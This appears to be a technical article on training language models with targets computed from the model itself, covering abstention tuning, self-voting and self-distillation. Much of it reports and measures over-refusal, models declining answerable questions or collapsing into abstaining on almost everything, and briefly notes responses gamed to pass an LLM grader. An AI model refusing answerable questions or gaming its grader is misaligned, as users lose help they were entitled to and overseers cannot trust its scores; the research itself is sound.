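# Training targets computed from the model being trained

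## What it means for a training target to depend on the model

Supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, starts from examples labeled with the correct answers. To build a spam filter, people label a few thousand emails as spam or not spam, and a training program then adjusts the filter's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels exist before training begins and would be the same if someone used them to train a different filter.

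In several methods for training language models, the training target (what the model learns to match or score well on) comes partly from the model itself or a recently saved copy of it, rather than entirely from a fixed answer key. Suppose a developer wants a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. The developer first has to test the model to find out which questions those are. The resulting answer key partly records how the model performed when it was tested, and training on that key changes the model.

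### Training vocabulary

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sampling means drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

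Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt x and a response y, and training makes y more likely by lowering −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses instead of copying given ones. A scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can score arithmetic, but nobody can write one that scores politeness or good judgement, so developers use preference comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which response a judge would prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning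 from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides this method into collecting the judgements, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy (the model being trained) against it, and notes that developers repeat these steps in practice.

Training is on-policy when the responses it uses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source or an older copy of the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the difference with a chess analogy. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach. Learning off-policy from a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach.

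Some methods train the model to match a whole distribution over next tokens, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over all tokens a.

KL divergence is not symmetric. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens while the student puts 90% on the first and 10% on the second, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.51 and KL(student ‖ teacher) is 0.37, using natural logarithms. The choice of direction affects what the student learns. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that KL(teacher ‖ student) gives weight to every alternative the teacher supports, while KL(student ‖ teacher) penalises the student for putting probability on tokens the teacher considers unlikely.

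### Fixed and model-dependent targets

A fixed target is a function of the input alone. A model-dependent target is a label, teacher distribution or reward whose value would change if the model being trained were different. It can be written as

target = T(x, s, e),

where x is the input, s is the snapshot (the saved copy of the model from which a batch of targets was computed) and e is the external signal, meaning whatever information in the target does not come from the model. A checked answer, a test result and a human judgement are all external signals.

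If the snapshot is the current model, a training step could close the gap between model and target by moving the model towards the target or by moving the target towards the model. The model learns nothing from the second, so the training program applies a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant during the step. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites the image-recognition method SimSiam, whose accuracy fell to 0.1% without a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient holds the target fixed only within a single step, so the target still changes if the developer computes the next one from the updated model.

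The families of methods differ in which part of the target the model supplies.

| Family | Part that depends on the model | Usual external signal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention tuning | Which label a question gets: the known answer or "I don't know" | An answer key |
| Self-distillation | The label's content: next-token probabilities from a copy of the model with extra context | The extra context, such as a worked solution or an error message |
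| Consistency training | The label's content: the model's own response to a cleaner version of the prompt | The choice of prompt pairs, and a filter for good responses |
| Constitutional self-critique | The label's content: a response the model has criticised and rewritten | Written principles |
| Self-voting | The score: agreement with the model's most common answer | None beyond the questions |
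| Self-judging | The score: a grade the model gives its own response | The grading instructions |
| Reward modelling | The data on which the scorer was trained: responses sampled from the policy | Human or AI preference judgements |

These differences determine how much damage a bad snapshot can do. In abstention tuning, the model can replace a good answer with "I don't know", but it cannot put a false answer into the answer key, as it can in self-voting. The target depends least directly on the model in reward modelling, since a finished reward model gives a particular response the same score however the policy changes. But the reward model's training data came from responses that an earlier policy tended to produce, and its scores are most trustworthy for similar responses.

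### Stale targets, feedback and drift

A target is stale if it was correct for the model snapshot it was computed from but would be different if recomputed from the current model. A glasses prescription becomes stale in the same way when the optician measured the eye correctly but the eye has since changed.

Targets computed from a model can quickly become outdated as it trains. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, to avoid adding new knowledge. They then re-tested it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its correctness score rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. Not every increase moves a question from "unknown" to "known", so the share of labels that became wrong was presumably smaller, but any "I don't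 know" label assigned before training was based on an outdated score.

Responses go out of date, as labels do. If a developer saves responses from an older copy of the model and scores them again, the scores are current, but the current model might no longer produce those responses. Song and Zheng make this point about teachers that re-score old text.

Feedback occurs when training on a target changes the model so that the next computed target shifts further in the same direction. In self-voting, the developer samples many responses to a question, treats the most common final answer as if it were correct (a pseudo-label) and rewards the responses that agree with it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can reinforce an error. If 18 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer and 14 give the right one, only the wrong responses are rewarded. The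 update makes the wrong answer more likely, so it tends to win the next vote by a larger margin. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this confirmation bias, the established term in self-training.

If the right answer had led by 18 to 14, the same loop would have strengthened it, which is why self-voting can work. But the votes look the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error in a majority vote into two parts in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The first part comes from chance in sampling and shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The second arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong. More votes only make that wrong result steadier, and without external supervision there is generally no way to identify this second kind of error.

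Drift is a change in behaviour that accumulates over many updates or rounds, although no single target specifies it. Similarly, if a carpenter measures each new plank against the previous one instead of the first, each error may be too small to notice, but the errors add up until the twentieth plank does not fit.

A model's behaviour can drift during training even when its updates don't affect the training targets. Thinking Machines sampled responses from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and then fine-tuned the same model on those responses without recomputing them during the run. On average this should have changed nothing, because the responses came from the model's own distribution. Yet its score on a test of following instructions fell at every learning rate (the size of each update) large enough to be practical. The company suggests, as a possible explanation, that each finite batch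 differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model slightly. The saved responses would then no longer match the current model's distribution, and further training on them would no longer be neutral even on average.

A rising score can also conceal drift. Robert and Qader report that after self-distillation, the share of problems the smaller Qwen3-8B solved in a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. This can happen even though every target in such a run directs the model towards a correct solution and none directs it to give up its less common ways of reaching one.

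Recomputing a stale target brings it up to date, but it also makes feedback possible, because the target can then change in response to training. Robert and Qader describe this dilemma for self-distillation, where a copy of the model serves as teacher. A frozen teacher soon becomes obsolete because it does not reflect the student's progress, but a teacher updated in step with the student absorbs the student's drift, leaving no independent reference to correct it.

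### The common procedure and its two choices

Despite their differences, the methods follow one procedure:

1. Probe a snapshot. The developer saves a copy of the model and samples responses from it, or reads off its probabilities.
2. Build the targets by combining what the probe found with the external signal.
3. Train the model on the targets, holding them constant within each step.
4. Probe again, either to compute new targets or to see what has changed.

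The "I don't know" procedure that Zhu and colleagues analyse is a simple example. For open-ended questions, they sample ten answers to each and compute the share that match the answer key. If the share is below a threshold, they replace the question's original answer with "I don't know"; otherwise they keep it. The basic method then fine-tunes on the mixture and stops after step 3. They added step 4 through the preliminary fine-tuning behind the 69% figure, so that they could leave out questions the model was already learning to answer.

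Researchers must choose how often to recompute the targets, and practice varies widely. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) generated each target response once, from the model's starting weights, and then made a single pass through the data. In *KARL*, an abstention method, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reassess whether a question is answerable during reinforcement learning, using the group of responses sampled just before each update. They object to labelling questions in advance because fixed labels miss changes in the model's ability during training.

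Some schedules fall in between, often for speed. In one experiment in *Sampler Replay* (2026), the system sampled 64 batches of responses at a time and then made 64 updates, so the data were between 0 and 63 updates old when the model learned from them. An external check scored the responses, so only the responses themselves became outdated. On two models of under a billion parameters, the basic methods failed at this lag. Some runs succeeded with corrections that reduce the weight of certain updates, but these corrections also slow the model's movement away from its snapshot, which alone may account for part of the benefit. Sixty-three updates is a small lag, so even a recent snapshot may be too old.

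Refreshing a reward model takes human labour. Casper and colleagues write that collecting new human judgements too often wastes much of the information in the old ones, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

The other choice is which external signal to keep. It matters most when targets are fresh, because the external signal is then the only part of the target that does not change with the model. An answer key is about the strongest signal available, but it can check only the answers that the model gives. For example, the rule in *KARL* rewards "I don't know" whenever no response in the sampled group is correct. Once a model has stopped attempting a question, none of its responses can be correct, so the rule keeps rewarding abstention even if the model could have answered. A second, stronger model can also supply labels, but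 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* points out that it may pass on its own biases.

### Why developers accept the trouble

A fixed dataset would avoid feedback altogether. One reason not to use one is that model responses in a fixed dataset usually come from an older model, and imitating them can make a newer model less capable. Irpan and colleagues call this capability staleness, and distinguish it from specification staleness, where the developer's rules have changed since the data was written. Their evidence is mixed. In tests of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, targets from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than targets from the model itself. In tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the old data came from the immediately preceding generation and gave sometimes better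 and sometimes worse results.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents to teach it their contents, and mixed in ordinary chat data so that it would keep its conversational skills. Chat responses sampled from Qwen3-8B itself preserved those skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. A model's own output can evidently be better training material than a more capable model's, at least when the aim is to preserve what the model already does.

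Training targets for abstention have to be computed from the model, because they depend on what that particular model can answer, and an ordinary answer key records only what is true. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, and notes that the resulting boundary depends on the current policy, the number of samples and the sampling settings. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The same question could therefore be labelled "known" in one round of sampling and "unknown" in the next, even if training hasn't changed the model.

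## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" from its own right and wrong answers

Ordinary fine-tuning encourages a language model to guess, because every question in the training data comes with an answer and none with an admission of ignorance. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed a remedy that much later work on abstention starts from:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
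2. Compare its answers with an answer key.
3. Where the model was right, keep the original answer as the training target. Where it was wrong, write "I don't know" instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

These steps describe a variant of R-Tuning. The main version keeps the correct answer for every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it in the training text. Zhang and colleagues tested replacing the answer as a side experiment. They saw two drawbacks in it, because it discards correct answers that the model could have learned from and leaves the tuned model unable to give an answer and express doubt about it. But later papers usually mean the replacement variant when they write "R-Tuning".

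The variant's first results were uneven. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the tuned LLaMA-7B attempted 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right, or 38% of all questions, the same share as before tuning. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the same model attempted under 10% of the questions and got 46% of those right, or about 4% of the whole exam, down from 27% before tuning. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so many of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.

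### What counts as knowing the answer

R-Tuning judged each question on a single answer. If the model gets a question right half the time, chance decides that question's label. Later researchers therefore sample several answers and set a threshold for how many must be correct, but they disagree widely about what the threshold should be.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers per question and by default counts a question as known only if all ten are correct. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an R-Tuning baseline that samples 256 answers per question and uses "I don't know" as the target only if none is correct. *KARL* counts a question as known if at least one response in a group of eight is correct. The table shows our calculation of how often a question would count as known under each rule if every sample were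 independent.

| Rule | Model is right 90% of the time | Model is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, which must be right | 90% | 10% |
| Ten answers, all right | 35% | Practically 0% |
| Eight answers, at least one right | Practically 100% | 57% |
| 256 answers, at least one right | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

Under the strictest rule, a question that the model nearly always gets right will probably be labelled "I don't know". Under the loosest, a question that it gets right once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of keeping its answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Cheng and colleagues found that more "I don't know" labels produced more refusals. They also trained one model on the labels from all their thresholds, with a confidence level stated in each prompt, so that a user could make it answer more or fewer questions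 without retraining it.

A developer can also measure certainty, meaning how far the model's answers agree with one another. One version of R-Tuning sampled ten answers to each question and computed their entropy,

u = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy received "I am unsure". This rule needs no answer key to sort the questions, and it usually made the tuned model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers were right. It has obvious weaknesses, though. Half the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows, and a wrong answer that the model gives ten times out of ten counts as certain.

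CRaFT, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses both the model's correctness and its certainty. On multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability the model assigns to the right option, and certainty is the negative entropy over the options. On open-ended questions, correctness is the share of the model's ten answers that match the key, and certainty is the average similarity in meaning between those answers.

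### Over-refusal

Abstention tuning often makes a model decline questions it could have answered correctly, which Zhu and colleagues call over-refusal. They report that accuracy fell by more than a third after R-Tuning-style training, from 45.05% to 28.57% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, which people originally typed into a search engine.

A fall in accuracy can have other causes as well, however. The same paper's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA help to separate them.

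| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Original model, prompt that invites "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered answers | 55.0% | 38.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers and "I don't know" labels | 45.4% | 13.2% |

Abstention tuning lowered accuracy by 21 points compared with the original model under an ordinary prompt. But the original model loses 13 of those points without any training when the prompt invites refusal. Compared with the original model under that prompt, tuning removed 8.5 points of correct answers and 7.6 points of wrong ones, which is still a poor result. This may be partly because the training data contained four "I don't know" targets for every real answer.

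Over-refusal can be much worse on kinds of questions that weren't in the tuning data. Gao and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The original model answered 81.7% of them correctly, while the tuned model answered 10.3% correctly and abstained on 87.8%.

One reason may be that supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to imitate and does not directly penalise a needless refusal. Cheng and colleagues reduced over-refusal with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Their pairs favoured a correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. They sampled the responses from a model that already had some abstention tuning, but used the original model to divide the questions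 into known and unknown.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the labels. The first, which they call static conflict, can occur even if the model's abilities never change. Two questions can have nearly identical internal representations (the lists of numbers a model uses to encode them) even though the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. The first question is then labeled with its answer and the second with "I don't know", and training the model to refuse the second can make it refuse the first too. The researchers paired each "I don't know" question with the closest known question, and many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97 (the maximum is 1, when two representations point in the same direction).

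Their remedy is to keep the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. This reduced the overlap between the two groups. On TriviaQA, it raised the tuned Llama-3 model's correct answers from 45.4% to 49.1%, but wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0%. On MMLU, both correct and wrong answers fell. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, this selection is also unlikely to put that question in the "I don't know" set, because the model looks certain.

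The theoretical argument for using certainty is less convincing than the measured overlap. Zhu and colleagues argue that correctness can jump between two nearly identical representations, while certainty changes smoothly. But the probability of the right answer also changes smoothly with the representation. The jump comes from the label, which switches from an answer to "I don't know" when correctness crosses the threshold. This suggests that the problem mainly affects borderline questions.

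In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) grade the model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers produce many misleading labels near the probe's boundary between known and unknown questions, a region they call the gray zone. They therefore apply the probe to the remaining questions, keep only the quarter farthest from the boundary, and use the probe's predictions to decide which of these get "I don't know".

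The tuned model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it both answers known questions and refuses unknown ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 on TriviaQA, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. Discarding borderline questions accounts for only part of the gain, because the probe's labels alone already gave 75.7 and 62.5. Discarding mattered more for Qwen3-8B, where the probe's labels alone lowered the TriviaQA score from 75.0 to 73.3, and discarding borderline questions raised it to 77.6.

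The labels on borderline questions presumably also go stale first, because a small change in the model can move those questions across the threshold. If so, leaving them out should also help with the second conflict, though An and colleagues did not test this.

### Labels that go out of date during fine-tuning

The second conflict that Zhu and colleagues identify, dynamic conflict, comes from stale labels. The model may learn to answer a question partway through training while the target remains "I don't know", so further training teaches it to decline a question it can now answer.

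Even a few such labels could affect how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2.5% of the responses in a fine-tuning dataset as abstentions, and four models of roughly one to seven billion parameters became more likely to abstain on questions with no known answer. But they had picked examples they estimated to be especially influential, and rewriting random ones had less effect.

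Zhu and colleagues used what they call rehearsal training on 1,000 questions that the model could already answer. As mentioned earlier, correctness then rose on 69% of the MMLU questions that had started below 0.5. With only 200 rehearsal questions, it rose on 64%.

Correctness rose much less often on TriviaQA, on only 12% of the questions that had started below 0.5, or 23% after rehearsal on 8,000 questions. Some of the gap with MMLU probably comes from how correctness is measured. On MMLU, any increase in the right option's probability counts as a rise, while on TriviaQA the score is the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, so it has to rise by at least a tenth. Some of the rises on TriviaQA will also be sampling noise.

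Correctness rose on only 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above. This pattern, with low scores mostly rising and high scores mostly not, would also appear if rehearsal had simply made the model less sure of its choices.

CRaFT uses rehearsal as a forecast. If M₀ is the original model, M̃ is the model after rehearsal and x is a question, the changes in correctness and certainty are

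Δμ = Cor(M̃, x) − Cor(M₀, x)

Δσ = Cer(M̃, x) − Cer(M₀, x).

These versions correct what is evidently a misprint. Both published formulas subtract the original model's certainty from the rehearsed model's correctness, which mixes two different quantities. CRaFT then discards any question whose correctness is below the threshold but rising, so that the question never receives an "I don't know" label. The final fine-tuning starts again from M₀ with the remaining data.

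Anyone implementing this rule has to decide how to treat questions whose correctness does not change, because the paper describes the rule in two ways. Its algorithm keeps an "I don't know" label only if Δμ is below zero, while one of its figure captions describes discarding questions with Δμ above zero. If the model misses an open-ended question ten times out of ten both before and after rehearsal, Δμ is zero. The caption's version would keep that question, but the algorithm as printed would drop it, even though it is one of the clearest cases for "I don't know".

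The results give the diagnosis limited support. If stale labels were a major cause of over-refusal, removing them should bring back correct answers. Zhu and colleagues tested the rehearsal filter without the certainty ranking on two models and four datasets. In all eight comparisons, the filtered model gave fewer correct answers than the model trained on R-Tuning-style labels. This may be because the filter changed which questions were labeled "I don't know" without reducing the share of those labels, so the training mixture still contained four refusals for every answer.

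The complete method, with both the filter and the certainty ranking, mostly made the models more cautious. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%, but correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%. The paper counts this as a large improvement because of how it scores the models. Its Truthful Helpfulness Score simplifies to

THS = C − W · (C₀ / W₀),

where C and W are the tuned model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are those of the original model. The original model had about two correct answers for every wrong one, so avoiding one error makes up for losing two correct answers. That may be a sensible exchange rate for some uses, but a method can do well on this score while making over-refusal worse.

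Stale labels can also distort the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues judge a refusal by whether the original model knew the answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that the tuned model may know different things, so a refusal counted as correct may be an over-refusal.

### Fixed rewards and the collapse into constant abstention

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's responses during training, so no labels need to be written in advance. *TruthRL* gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for "I don't know" when p is above 0.5.

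A developer could keep the labels independent of the model by rewarding abstention only on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) does this with questions that have missing conditions or false premises. The dataset determines which questions are unanswerable, so those labels stay correct as the model learns. But on answerable questions, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model that doesn't know the answer scores better by guessing. The reward therefore trains it to recognise defective questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

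In *TruthRL*, too, the reward for a particular response is fixed. But the training update depends on the model's other responses, because the method uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and compares every reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and the model learns to abstain more. A group discourages abstention only if it has more correct answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues describe groups that include a correct answer as discouraging abstention, but in a group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.5, so an abstention with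 a reward of 0 still gets a positive advantage.

Their own results show little sign of over-refusal. On Natural Questions without access to documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its correct answers only fell from 43.9% to 43.8%.

Gao and colleagues got much worse results with the same three rewards. Accuracy dropped early in every run, and with a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped, because all the responses in a group earned the same reward and every advantage was zero. The researchers found that most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early training therefore mostly pushed the model towards saying "I don't know" before it could improve its answers.

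Even a small reward for refusing can make a model refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. When refusal also earned 0, the model answered 49.3% of test questions correctly and refused 1.7%. When refusal earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

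This is surprising given the raw rewards, under which a 6% chance of success would make answering worthwhile. GRPO's normalisation probably explains it. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the refusal reward. By our calculation, the refusal's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether it earned 0.05 or 1. A small reward for refusal produces a small push towards it only if the group also contains correct answers, and an untrained search agent may produce few.

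Collapse under a fixed reward seems to depend heavily on how well the model can do the task when training begins. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful examples from a stronger model, a refusal reward of 0.2 led to 23.9% refusals and 48.8% correct answers. Even a reward of 0.8 produced only 44.1% refusals.

### Rewards that follow what the model can answer

The search-agent researchers also tried a different refusal reward for each question. They measured the success rate p₀ of a saved model that always answered, and set the basic refusal reward to 1 − p₀^γ. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values encourage the model to answer. During training, a correction lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than the saved success rates predict, and raises it when it refuses less often.

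With γ = 0.2 and the preliminary fine-tuning, the model answered 52.9% of questions correctly and refused 19.2%. Without a refusal reward, it answered 55.2% correctly and refused 1.2%. The share of attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, a large gain in reliability for a relatively small loss of correct answers. The method also did not collapse when training started without the preliminary examples.

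But p₀ comes from a snapshot, so it can become outdated. The method treats any success rate below 5% as 5%, which gives a basic refusal reward of 0.45. Before the correction, the model would need a 45% chance of success on such a question for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing, however much it had learned since the snapshot. The correction does not remove the problem, because its target refusal rate comes from the same old measurements. But because those measurements are fixed, they cannot shift as the model becomes more cautious, which protects against runaway feedback.

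*KARL* makes the opposite choice and relies on the model's current responses. Its rewards are:

| Sampled group | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response is correct | Cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

The reward for "I don't know" changes from positive to negative as soon as one response in the group is correct. If the model learns a new fact and produces it even once in eight attempts, it is penalized for abstaining on that question.

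These rewards alone do not prevent excessive abstention, so Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update, so it cannot push the model towards abstaining. The other half use the rewards in the table, which keep the model from ceasing to abstain altogether. In the second stage, all questions use the rewards in the table.

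Both parts of the first stage are needed. When training used the table's rewards from the beginning, the model abstained on 50.0% of Natural Questions and answered 36.0% correctly. When the whole first stage used the simpler reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and by the second stage the model no longer sampled any abstentions.

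The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, all from the *KARL* experiments.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

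KARL gave many more correct answers than R-Tuning and slightly fewer wrong ones. Its advantage over TruthRL is less clear, because it gave 7.8 points more correct answers but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. On the score that Gao and colleagues prefer, KARL leads by 66.8 to 59.8. Wei and colleagues instead subtract wrong answers from correct ones, and by that measure KARL leads by only 26.0 to 23.4. TruthRL was also more cautious in this test than in its developers' own test on the same dataset, with fewer correct answers (34.9% against 43.8%) and far fewer wrong ones (11.5% against 30.9%). The testing conditions evidently differed, since even the untrained model scored 38.7% in this test and 43.9% in the developers' test.

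Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL improved on the original model's accuracy. But training with a reward for correct answers alone reached 56.3% accuracy, 13.6 points above KARL. Some of that difference must be lucky guesses, and some is probably KARL declining questions it could have answered, which a comparison with the original model cannot show. The second stage reduced wrong answers by 14.7 points and correct answers by 7.9 points.

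The choice of training questions also matters. When trained on questions that the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time, KARL abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. A model that rarely fails in training has little opportunity to learn when to abstain. Training on questions that the original model answered correctly only about 10% of the time gave results close to those of the standard run.

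When the grader was a language model that classified every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, training encouraged ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. Gao and colleagues therefore search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and send only the remaining responses to the model that checks correctness.

### How abstaining raises the bar for answering

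*KARL* computes its labels from current responses, so they have little time to become outdated, but they can still create a feedback loop. The following calculation is our own and uses raw expected reward.

Suppose the model is about to produce one more response to a question. Of the other responses in the group, k attempt an answer and any remaining ones abstain. Each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others.

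If the model answers, it earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2p − 1. If it abstains, it earns +1 only when all k other attempts are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The average reward for abstaining is therefore 2(1 − p)^k − 1. Answering is better only if

p > (1 − p)^k.

| Other responses that attempt an answer (k) | Success rate above which answering is better |
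|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.20 |
| 3 | About 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | None |

If the model gets a question right 30% of the time and the seven other responses all attempt it, answering earns −0.40 on average and abstaining earns −0.84, so answering has the higher reward. If only three of the others attempt it, answering still earns −0.40 but abstaining earns −0.31, so abstaining now has the higher reward even though the model's ability hasn't changed. As the model abstains more, fewer responses can show that the question is answerable, which raises the average reward for abstaining further. Once all the other responses are abstentions, another abstention always earns +1.

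The actual break-even points will differ, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group and the number of attempts varies between groups. *TruthRL*'s raw rewards put the break-even point at 0.5 regardless of the other responses. *KARL*'s break-even point is lower while the model attempts answers often, and rises as the model abstains more. This may be why *KARL*'s first stage, which keeps the model attempting answers while it is still improving, matters so much.

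The experiments with group size only partly fit this account. With groups of four, KARL abstained on 56.8% of Natural Questions and answered 32.2% correctly. With groups of eight, it abstained on 40.6% and answered 42.7% correctly. Gao and colleagues explain that small groups often miss a correct answer the model could have given, and so mark answerable questions as unknown. Larger groups should further lower the success rate needed to favor answering, to about 0.13 when 15 other responses attempt the question. Yet groups of 16 produced 42.2% abstentions and 41.8% correct answers, no better than groups of eight, and required more computation.

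## Self-distillation and what the teacher copy is shown

In self-distillation, the model supplies the content of its training target one token at a time, whereas in abstention tuning its results decide which of two ready-made targets a question gets. The developer runs two copies of the same model, a student and a self-teacher, on the same problem. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the self-teacher's prompt also contains privileged information, such as a worked solution or an error message. The student learns to match the self-teacher's predictions.

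The self-teacher is no more capable than the student, but the extra text can make its predictions much better. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on choosing the correct software tool call. The model solved 42% of the examples from the request alone and 100% when its prompt included a demonstration for that example. Self-distillation is meant to move this improvement into the weights, so that the model keeps it without the demonstration.

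### From context distillation to the 2026 methods

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes context distillation (Snell and colleagues, 2022) as a close forerunner. In context distillation, a model answers questions with helpful text in its prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes the same model to give those answers without the text. The student therefore learns off-policy, from responses that the better-informed copy wrote.

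Three papers from January 2026 changed the method so that the student writes the response and the self-teacher only scores it. Zhao and colleagues called their version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a name that others now use for the whole family. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), and Shenfeld and colleagues introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

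| Method | Privileged information | Self-teacher's weights | Divergence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A reference solution | Frozen at the starting model | KL(teacher ‖ student), with a cap on each token's contribution |
| SDPO | Test output, a correct attempt by the same model, or both | Follow the student slowly | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL |
| SDFT | An expert's demonstration | Follow the student slowly | KL(teacher ‖ student) |

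### One training step

A step of OPSD works like this:

1. The student reads a problem x and writes a response y, of at most 1,024 tokens in the main experiments.
2. The training program places that response after the self-teacher's prompt, which contains x, the reference solution c and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The self-teacher writes nothing. In one pass over the response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
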